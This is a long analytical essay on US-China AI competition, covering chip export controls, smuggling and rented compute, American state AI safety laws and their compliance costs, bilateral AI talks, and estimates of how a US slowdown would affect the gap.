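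The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to interpret. CSIS and FAI both expected the controls to matter more with each generation of chips, but Chinese models were about as far behind in late 2026 as they had been on average from 2023 to 2025. That seems to weaken the defenders' case, but Washington did not tighten the controls steadily. It let H20 sales resume in 2025 and opened the way to H200 sales in 2026, and Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad until November 2026. Distillation may also have made up for some of the missing computing power.

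### What the controls did for Huawei

The controls brought Huawei customers but also took away its best supplier. According to CSIS, Huawei had planned for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, to make its AI chips in 2020. Beijing had already ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years, so Huawei would have had a protected market anyway. Then Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia gained the business.

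Huawei later got around the ban. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend processors for shell companies acting for Huawei. Each 910C chip contains two of these processors, so there were enough for a million chips, of which about 750,000 would survive assembly. Each chip performs 60% as well as an H100 when running models, so together they would match about 450,000 H100s. That is more than twice the size of the largest American cluster of early 2025, but the processors were a one-off supply from a Taiwanese factory.

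SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, was producing about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre line at that time. A wafer holds about 80 Ascend processors, of which only about 16 worked fully. If the whole line had made Ascend processors, Huawei could have assembled about 120,000 good 910Cs a month. But SMIC also made Huawei's phone processors there, and every AI chip needed high-bandwidth memory from Huawei's stockpile or from Chinese suppliers who were only starting to make it.

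RAND thought Huawei was falling further behind because its 910B chip was only 1.2 times better than the previous version, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. The four-to-one gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips in 2026 fits that view.

Sceptics can fairly answer that manufacturers improve with practice, and that the controls guarantee Huawei the customers it needs to improve. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his earlier worries about chips had eased. He said more than 2,000 companies were working to make China at least 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. If the companies succeed, the controls may have created a serious rival to Nvidia, even if they held Chinese AI back in the meantime. The 2025 order not to buy an Nvidia chip could mean that Beijing already thought Chinese chips were good enough, or that it would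 accept worse ones for a few years to help Huawei.

### Smuggled, rented and legal chips

The growth in chip smuggling is evidence that the controls leaked, but also rough evidence that the 2023 rule hurt Chinese companies. CSIS, citing the technology news site The Information, says there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s. By early 2024, after the 2023 rule, the trade was large. Reporters found eight smuggling networks, each with more than $100 million in deals. Few companies would have taken the trouble if the chips they could still buy legally had been just as good.

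Smugglers have copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines to fool inspectors. The Bureau had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025 to police all its controls, not just those on chips. More recently, according to Voice of America, Reuters found Chinese projects worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, though that sum includes buildings and power supplies.

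The best-known suspected case of Nvidia equipment being diverted to China is unproven. It involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese companies including Alibaba. According to Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026), an American official who visited a Malaysian data centre in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging and worried that it might be on its way to China. Nvidia defended its dealings with Megaspeed.

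Chinese companies probably got more computing power by renting it than by smuggling chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was among the top customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

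Chinese companies also kept buying from Nvidia legally. Observer reports that sales to customers headquartered in China were $7.9 billion in one quarter of 2026, nearly as much as Nvidia sold to China in the whole year between the first two rules. This does not necessarily contradict Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, because the figure is based on where customers are headquartered and can include chips in other countries. It can also include products other than AI chips.

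Access on this scale makes the controls look weaker, which supports Brookings' complaint about loopholes. It also undermines Brookings' other argument, because the more chips Chinese companies could get, the less scarcity there was to make them inventive.

### The China that nobody can observe

CSIS says China might already have overtaken the United States without the controls. It points out that leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much as American ones on data centres before 2022. But American spending then rose enormously, and it isn't clear that Chinese companies would have kept up even if they could have bought any chip. The sceptics' case is similarly uncertain, because nobody knows how efficient DeepSeek would have been with unlimited H100s.

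A fair test would need figures for the computing power used to build many Chinese and American models, from before and after each rule. Researchers could then check whether Chinese developers' efficiency improved faster than American developers' once chips became scarce. Few companies publish such figures. Each rule would also have to take companies by surprise, so that they could not prepare as Huawei did for the memory rule. And it would have to affect some companies much more than others, so that researchers could use the less affected ones to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

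The rental rule could provide something close to this in 2027, although many companies expected it. Some Chinese developers probably rely heavily on chips rented abroad, while others own most of what they use. The companies that rent should fall behind those that own if chips are the main constraint, but keep up or even gain if scarcity drives invention. This comparison would also reduce the confusion from the new American defences against distillation, provided those defences hurt both groups about equally. Researchers would still need to know how much each company rented before the rule. The Bureau may learn some of this from licence applications, but it has no obvious reason to publish it.

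## Whether safety laws slow American developers

The safety laws that American states have passed so far do little to slow American developers, unlike export controls, which deprive Chinese developers of chips. The state laws require a handful of large companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The direct cost is tiny compared with what those companies spend, and almost none of the required work delays a model. Opponents have a stronger case when they worry about what legislators might add later.

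### What the laws require

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training, annual audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| California SB 53 (2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million |
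| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same | Similar, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Much the same | Similar, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (from 2027) | Developers who volunteer | Outside assessment of their systems | None for staying out |
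| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's heavier duties apply to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Each large developer must explain how it tests for such risks, how it reduces them and how it protects its model weights from theft. It must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A smaller company that trains an equally large model need only publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious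 incidents.

SB 813 created a voluntary framework, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* explains. It sets up organisations that can assess AI systems, but developers do not have to use them.

Illinois does require an audit, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, not whether a model is safe to release.

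The European duties resemble the American ones but carry much larger fines. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 100 times the highest in Illinois or New York. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Act applies to anyone who offers a covered model in Europe, so Chinese companies that want European customers have the same duties. New York's law likewise covers developers who make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer can't avoid the law by moving its headquarters, although New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

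### What compliance costs

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply with a June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, opposed the bill, so he had no reason to choose a method that understated the work. The draft was also stricter than the final law.

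Chatbots' guesses are still poor evidence. Rinehart had tried the same method on a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports on large models. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the chatbots' first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company, while the official figure worked out to 333. Industry groups called the official figure far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500, though the basis for that estimate is unclear.

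A generous allowance for error makes little difference to a company as large as OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Suppose it had to pay for compliance out of that budget. IFP's estimate, as ChinaTalk reports it, implies that each halving of compute costs a developer about 3.25 months. The setback is therefore:

setback in months = 3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − share of compute lost))

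| Annual compliance cost | Share of $5 billion | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| $283,000 (2,810 hours at a lawyer's wage of $100.61) | 0.006% | 12 minutes |
| $1.1 million (the same hours at a contractor's rate of $395) | 0.02% | 46 minutes |
| $10 million (an invented figure, to allow for audits and other states) | 0.2% | 7 hours |
| $850 million (see below) | 17% | 27 days |

The last row uses the most alarming figure available, an estimate cited in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. But the estimate dates from 2021, before the EU added its duties for general-purpose models. The paper also cites a maximum of €400,000 for some types of system, which is much closer to the other rows. Applying the 17% to a frontier developer's entire research budget is almost certainly wrong, but even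 doing so implies a delay of less than a month.

The calculation treats money and compute as interchangeable, which understates the slowdown if compliance work falls on a few senior researchers who would otherwise be improving models. But much of this work is not new. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so the law added only the requirements they were not already meeting.

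The fines are also small. A $1 million fine equals less than two hours of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing. Fines this small make it hard to argue that the state laws are crippling, or that companies will obey them only because they fear the penalty.

### Reports that can wait and tests that cannot

A rule that costs little to follow could still do harm if it delayed a company's releases. SB 53 mostly avoids this. The developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a model, and can include the information in the system card, a technical document that large developers usually publish already. The developer doesn't need the state's approval to release the model. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and Illinois's audits are annual and not tied to model releases.

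The law could delay a release indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model without them would be illegal. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wanted to avoid delays could make vaguer promises.

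SB 1047 would have gone further by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The draft of the RAISE Act that Rinehart examined had a similar test. A careful company might have held a model back for weeks while its lawyers and engineers argued about what "unreasonable" meant.

Amodei now wants a rule that would deliberately cause delays. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his June 2026 essay calling for outside experts to test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. If testing took a month and began only when the model was finished, customers would get each model a month later, but the developer could keep training its successor.

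### What earlier rules did to innovation

The best-studied precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Google also changed its own app rules during those years, so it is harder to tell how much of the decline the law caused.

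Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small companies, so the market became 17% more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

Both results should worry a small company facing a broad law. They apply poorly to SB 53, because the GDPR covered businesses of almost every size, including app developers who might earn a few hundred euros a year. Having to write a report won't put a frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue out of business. If anything, the second study suggests that the largest companies cope with regulation better than their competitors do. That supports Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture more than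 the claim that rules would make the United States lose its lead.

The law professor Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, accepts that privacy law imposes real costs, especially on small firms. But she argues that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because its capital markets are fragmented, its bankruptcy rules are harsh, and its immigration and employment laws make hiring harder.

Abiri also gives examples of regulation that seems to have helped innovators. Britain's financial regulator let selected firms try out new products under supervision, in what it called a sandbox. Firms that took part raised 15% more money and got authorised 40% faster. But the regulator chose the firms, so they may have been unusually promising. The 40% figure also compares the sandbox with the regulator's ordinary approval process, so it doesn't measure how fast the firms would have moved with no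 approval process.

His other main example is a review of 58 studies that found environmental rules encourage innovation. Polluters often respond to a limit by inventing cleaner equipment, which they can then sell. A similar law might encourage AI companies to invent better safety tests, but those tests would not necessarily make their models more capable.

There is less evidence on relocation. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The survey measured only intentions, which the organisation behind it blamed on shortages of skilled staff and investment. It is weak evidence of whether a company with thousands of employees and several data centres would leave California to avoid publishing a document.

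### The opponents' better argument

Defenders of the industry can accept all of this about SB 53 and still object that developers will face many laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". Ball warned in 2025 that if Texas created a regulator with broad powers over AI, other states would rush to create their own. New York has since given a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

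State laws on frontier models have so far been fairly uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says they have created "essentially a national framework". A company can satisfy all three laws by meeting the shortest deadline and the strictest audit requirement. Even if all 50 states passed their own versions and a company paid $1.1 million for each, the total would be $55 million, which would delay a developer of OpenAI's size by less than two days.

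Conflicting laws would slow developers more than duplicate ones would. A single state with the power to block a release could also slow them more than 50 states that only required reports. If New York blocked a model, for example, its developer might not want to release it everywhere else.

Opponents can also argue that legislators rarely stop at requiring disclosure. California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois required them the following year. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia is studying outside verification and that two members of Congress have drafted a federal bill to require it. But legislators have also weakened bills. California followed SB 1047 with the much milder SB 53, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that the state cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million. New York weakened the RAISE Act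 to bring it closer to California's law.

Audits could become a bottleneck if several companies need them at the same time. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, which are lobbying against audits, have called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Even Anthropic, which supports audits, wants the government to help fund and license new evaluators. Delays would be a much bigger problem for a safety test required before a model's release than for an annual audit.

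The cost of liability is harder to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework. A published promise could also help someone suing the company after a disaster, even for ordinary negligence. A single large verdict could cost far more than the statutory fines. Companies may therefore become more cautious than the laws require, though it is hard to tell excessive caution from the caution legislators wanted.

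The companies covered by the existing laws don't seem to fear them much. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many smaller technology companies, objected to SB 53, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. One explanation is that the leading companies can easily afford to comply and expect the rules to burden their competitors.

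For now, the thresholds exempt most small developers. At the price DeepSeek paid for V3, a training run that reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million. The laws could still reach small developers if legislators lower the threshold, or if computing becomes so much cheaper that ordinary models exceed a threshold fixed in 2025. California must review its definitions every year, partly to prevent this.

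Open-weight developers have more to fear from the kind of recall rule Leavy warned about, though much would depend on whether it covered copies already downloaded. Ball notes that a bill to let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models nearly became part of a defence bill in 2024. No state law in force goes that far.

### Caps and licences

A limit on training compute would slow developers far more than the RAISE Act. Suppose Congress froze each developer's compute at its current level for a year in which frontier compute would otherwise have grown 4.6-fold. Each developer would end the year with less than a quarter of the compute it had expected. Under the formula used above, that would put it about seven months behind where it would have been, compared with 46 minutes for the RAISE Act.

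A licence to train could cost a developer almost nothing if the regulator approved it while the developer was still preparing its training run. If approval took longer and the developer had no other use for its chips, each month of waiting would waste about $400 million of a $5 billion annual budget. Developers can publish a safety framework without waiting for approval, so the low cost of requiring one does not show that a licence or a cap would be cheap.

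## Whether each country speeds up in answer to the other

American safety laws have burdened developers so lightly that Beijing has had little to respond to. R1, the chip rules and Amodei's call for pacing are better tests of whether one country speeds up because of what the other does.

A reaction is a change in spending, release dates or policy that follows the other side's move and would not have happened without it. That last condition is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2025 without R1. But researchers can often check whether a plan had been announced before the event that supposedly caused it, and many apparent reactions turn out to have been announced earlier.

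### What Americans did after R1

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, but it had announced the model in December and had always planned to release it around the end of January. R1 may have affected how OpenAI released the model more than when. OpenAI gave o3-mini to free users, who had never had o1, and within a week it began showing them more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, arrived in August, later than Altman had suggested in February.

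OpenAI's change of mind about open weights is a stronger candidate for a response to DeepSeek. Eleven days after R1 came out, Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights. That August, it published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019. DeepSeek very likely had something to do with this, but publishing a model weaker than the company's best does not speed up progress at the frontier.

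American companies did not cut their investment, though some investors had feared they would. Microsoft kept to the $80 billion it had announced on 3 January for its financial year. Meta said on 24 January that it would spend $60 to 65 billion in 2025, and raised the range in April. Alphabet and Amazon announced plans for about $75 billion and $100 billion in early February. These were all large increases, but R1 probably explains little of the total, because companies prepare such budgets over many months and these four were also competing with one another.

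The White House's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", came out in July 2025, six months after R1's release, but it probably did not begin as a response to DeepSeek. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, after the release but before the panic, and he had promised during his campaign to undo Biden's AI policy. DeepSeek does seem to have influenced two parts of the plan, the encouragement of American open-weight models and the instruction for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

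### What China did in 2025

On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met the founders of China's leading private companies, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Jack Ma. Ma had largely disappeared from public life after regulators cracked down on his businesses in 2020. The meeting signaled to officials and investors that Beijing supported technology companies again. But China had already been trying to revive private business because its economy was weak, and it had published a draft law to protect private firms in October 2024. Premier Li Qiang had also invited Liang to a meeting on 20 January, a week before the American panic over DeepSeek.

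A week after Xi's meeting, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. The timing suggests that DeepSeek, a domestic rival, was one cause. Alibaba had already released a new Qwen model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, when most of China stops work. Companies in both countries seem to react fastest to competitors who might take their customers, whether those competitors are domestic or foreign.

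China's "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, came out in August 2025, a month after the American plan. Its targets for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices are more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But Li Qiang had launched the initiative in March 2024, so neither R1 nor Trump's plan can have inspired it.

China's response to the H200 chip is more revealing. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026) described as about six times as powerful as the H20, a chip that Chinese ones had largely matched. Reuters reported in January that Chinese officials had told companies to buy the H200 only when necessary, although Beijing then approved some orders. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi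 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind" in doing so.

China's drive to make its own chips did not weaken when the United States relaxed its restrictions, though it should have if the restrictions were the cause. Beijing may have wanted independence regardless, or it may have concluded after three years of changing rules that Washington could cut off supplies again. The second explanation would still be a reaction, but to the whole history of the controls, so no single concession would undo it. In either case, China accepted less computing power now in return for a safer supply later, which means more effort but slower progress for at least a few years.

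### Retaliation and truce

The clearest cases of action and reaction are in trade. In 2025, China restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump then backed down and the two governments agreed to a truce, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

The truce then held back the American chip rules. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent spent months pushing for the rule on rented computing power, while Trump's wish for good relations with Xi delayed it. The administration issued the rule on 16 November 2026, during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage and Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but in early December it was still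 too early to tell whether China would carry them out.

Fear of retaliation therefore seems to have made Washington more cautious for much of 2026. Anyone who expects every move by one country to provoke a bigger one by the other has to explain this caution as well as the earlier tariff war.

### Industrial use or superintelligence

How China would respond to an American slowdown depends partly on what its leaders want. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese officials say they want only specialised systems that raise productivity and improve daily life, not an all-powerful superintelligence.

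China's published plans mostly emphasise applying AI. The AI Plus plan is about using it in factories, hospitals, shops and government offices. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. But in April 2023 the Politburo had said that China should take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, which is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence" but can also mean AI that is merely general-purpose. The state's 2017 plan had already set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

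Specialists interpret this record differently. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, has argued for years that China is seriously pursuing general intelligence, partly by routes that Americans neglect, such as brain-inspired research. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard told the Los Angeles Times that China has "a much clearer vision" of what it wants from the race, which fits either view.

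The companies are clearer about their aims than the government is. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has a roadmap to superintelligence. Beijing does not stop them, but it has not visibly given them the means to get there either, since Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2025.

The H200 episode is the best evidence about the priorities of China's leaders. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and wanted to build it first, would have told its companies to buy every H200 they could. China's did the opposite. It might still want superintelligence but expect it to take ten years, in which case building up its own chip industry first would make sense. The evidence suggests that Beijing was not in a hurry in early 2026, but its priorities could change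 quickly if an American system alarmed it.

### The rules on Chinese developers

Chinese developers had binding rules two years before California passed SB 53, although opponents of American restriction often assume that only the West restrains itself. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under official guidance from 2024, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Most of these risks concern a model's output, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates or breaks copyright. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material.

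These rules delayed models in 2023 but have since become routine, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. They exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company can train a model of any size at any speed as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public. In that respect they resemble SB 53. Neither government limits how fast its developers may improve their models, which is the kind of restraint that matters in an argument about pacing.

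China may be moving closer to controls on dangerous capabilities. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reported in July that Beijing was moving towards requiring China's most capable models to stay closed and available only to approved users. He thinks regulators could easily adapt their existing content review to cover safety. Tom's Hardware reports that the Standardization Administration of China, working with the internet regulator, has also said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control.

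American officials had just done something similar. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline within days of its launch, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes. MacCarthy calls this use of export controls a de facto licensing regime. He says each government fears the other will use its models for cyberattacks.

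In this case, one country's restriction coincided with tighter controls in the other, the opposite of what we would expect if each sped up in answer to the other. The two governments may simply have noticed the same danger at the same time. Neither set of controls paces AI development, because both apply to finished models.

### Chinese answers to the call for pacing

Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei's September proposal almost at once. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper good global governance, according to Qi. Li Yong, a trade researcher Qi interviewed, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

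China Daily made a better objection, quoted by Tom's Hardware: "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." Amodei's plan does leave room for an agreement with China, though it also calls for tighter chip controls. China Daily did not reject cooperation and pointed to the planned talks between the two governments as a practical opportunity.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to do this work as well as he can within a year. He writes that he keeps going because other companies would build the same models without him, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone.

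Liu describes the prisoner's dilemma as a participant in it. A promise by American companies to slow down would not be enough for him, because he worries about every competitor and thinks the world would be worse if Anthropic stayed ahead. One engineer cannot represent an industry, but his post went viral in China, and it suggests that safety arguments from Anthropic are less persuasive there than the same arguments would be from someone else.

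Chinese companies did not slow down. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that they released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's essay. Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. But a model takes months to build, so most of the 16 must have been well under way before the essay was published. American developers also had not agreed to slow down, so we cannot tell from September 2026 how Chinese companies would behave if they did.

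### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments started talking about AI again in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to new safety talks at their Beijing summit in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former American officials quoted there thought the talks would be useful even without an agreement, because Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

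In September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, at the Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). But Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year, perhaps two, CBS News reports. If he believes the lead is that long, he has little reason to bargain, though most measurements put it at about half that or less.

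The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. But he told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

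The two countries had made little progress on the incident channel. In September the White House said they had agreed to establish one. By November they had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement appeared in official statements, but no written statement from Shenzhen mentions the new one, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes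 that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The new agreement restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit how fast developers build it.

### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend modest talks in which experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and both governments leave export controls off the agenda. These talks could probably begin soon, but they would not slow AI development in either country.

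In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore threaten to throttle Chinese AI, they argue, and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a deal under which both countries slow down. Amodei, by contrast, wants to hold China back so that America can pace by itself for a while.

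The threat can work only if it would hurt China and China believes that Washington would lift it in return for a deal. One reason to think it would hurt is that Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that the chip restrictions are "the key obstacle to China's AI progress". But China's government discourages its companies from buying H200s, so an offer of more would have little value to it. Better chips might tempt Beijing, but Washington could not take them back if China later broke the agreement. Washington also eased its rules twice within a year and then tightened them, which makes a promise to lift the threat hard to believe.

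Whether a deal leaves China permanently second depends on what the deal limits. Suppose China trails by six and a half months of normal progress.

| What both countries agree to | What happens to the gap | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Move at half speed | It stays the same size, but China needs 13 months to cover it instead of 6.5 | China |
| Keep compute at today's levels | The US keeps roughly 9 to 16 times as much | China |
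| Stop at the same level of capability | It closes once China reaches that level | The US |

A deal that China could accept would probably require the United States to give up some of its lead, which is why the threat matters. Countries sometimes agree to come second. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, partly because it could not afford to compete with American shipyards. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A twelve-year pause in AI development would be very useful, but the treaty shows that a country can come to resent an inferior ratio.

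AI is harder to count than battleships were, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres, but they could not see a better algorithm. If both countries had agreed to move at half speed and China secretly returned to full speed, it would still need 13 months to draw level, so the United States could accept inspections that took several months to detect cheating. Any American cheating, however, would immediately put China further behind, so China has at least as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections.

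American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation. Until that changes, nobody will find out whether China would accept the trade.

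## What a deliberate American slowdown would do to the gap

If China will not accept a deal, the United States could still slow down alone. ChinaTalk examined that possibility in December 2026. Other writers had proposed ways to slow American developers, and IFP had estimated how much distillation helps Chinese ones, but ChinaTalk found that nobody had combined the two.

Limits on compute, or on using AI to do AI research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release would probably leave the true gap about the same, and might widen it. ChinaTalk argues that this strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with China.

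Simple arithmetic mostly supports that conclusion for slowdowns of about six months, but supports it much less for a complete stop of a year.

### Giving up compute

On IFP's figures, a developer that gives up half its compute falls back only about 3.25 months.

The table starts with a 16-fold American advantage in compute and a lead of 6.5 months. How much of the lead remains depends on how distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. It might always shorten the gap by the same number of months, or it might always close about half of whatever gap their shortage of chips creates.

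| American compute given up | Advantage left | Lead if copying is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | None | 3.25 months |
| Seven-eighths | 2 times | China ahead | 1.6 months |

The third column becomes implausible towards the bottom, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. Halving American compute would therefore probably shorten the American lead by 1.6 to 3.25 months, and the United States would still be ahead.

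A freeze is riskier than a single cut because it sets developers back further the longer it lasts. If American developers had to hold their compute at today's level instead of increasing it 4.6-fold a year, they would rely on better algorithms alone and advance at about 40% of their old speed. Chinese developers moving at full speed would catch up in about 11 months. But they could maintain that speed only if their own compute kept growing 4.6-fold a year, which looks doubtful now that Washington is restricting the chips they rent. If Chinese compute stopped growing too, both sides would slow to about the same speed and the gap would stay the same.

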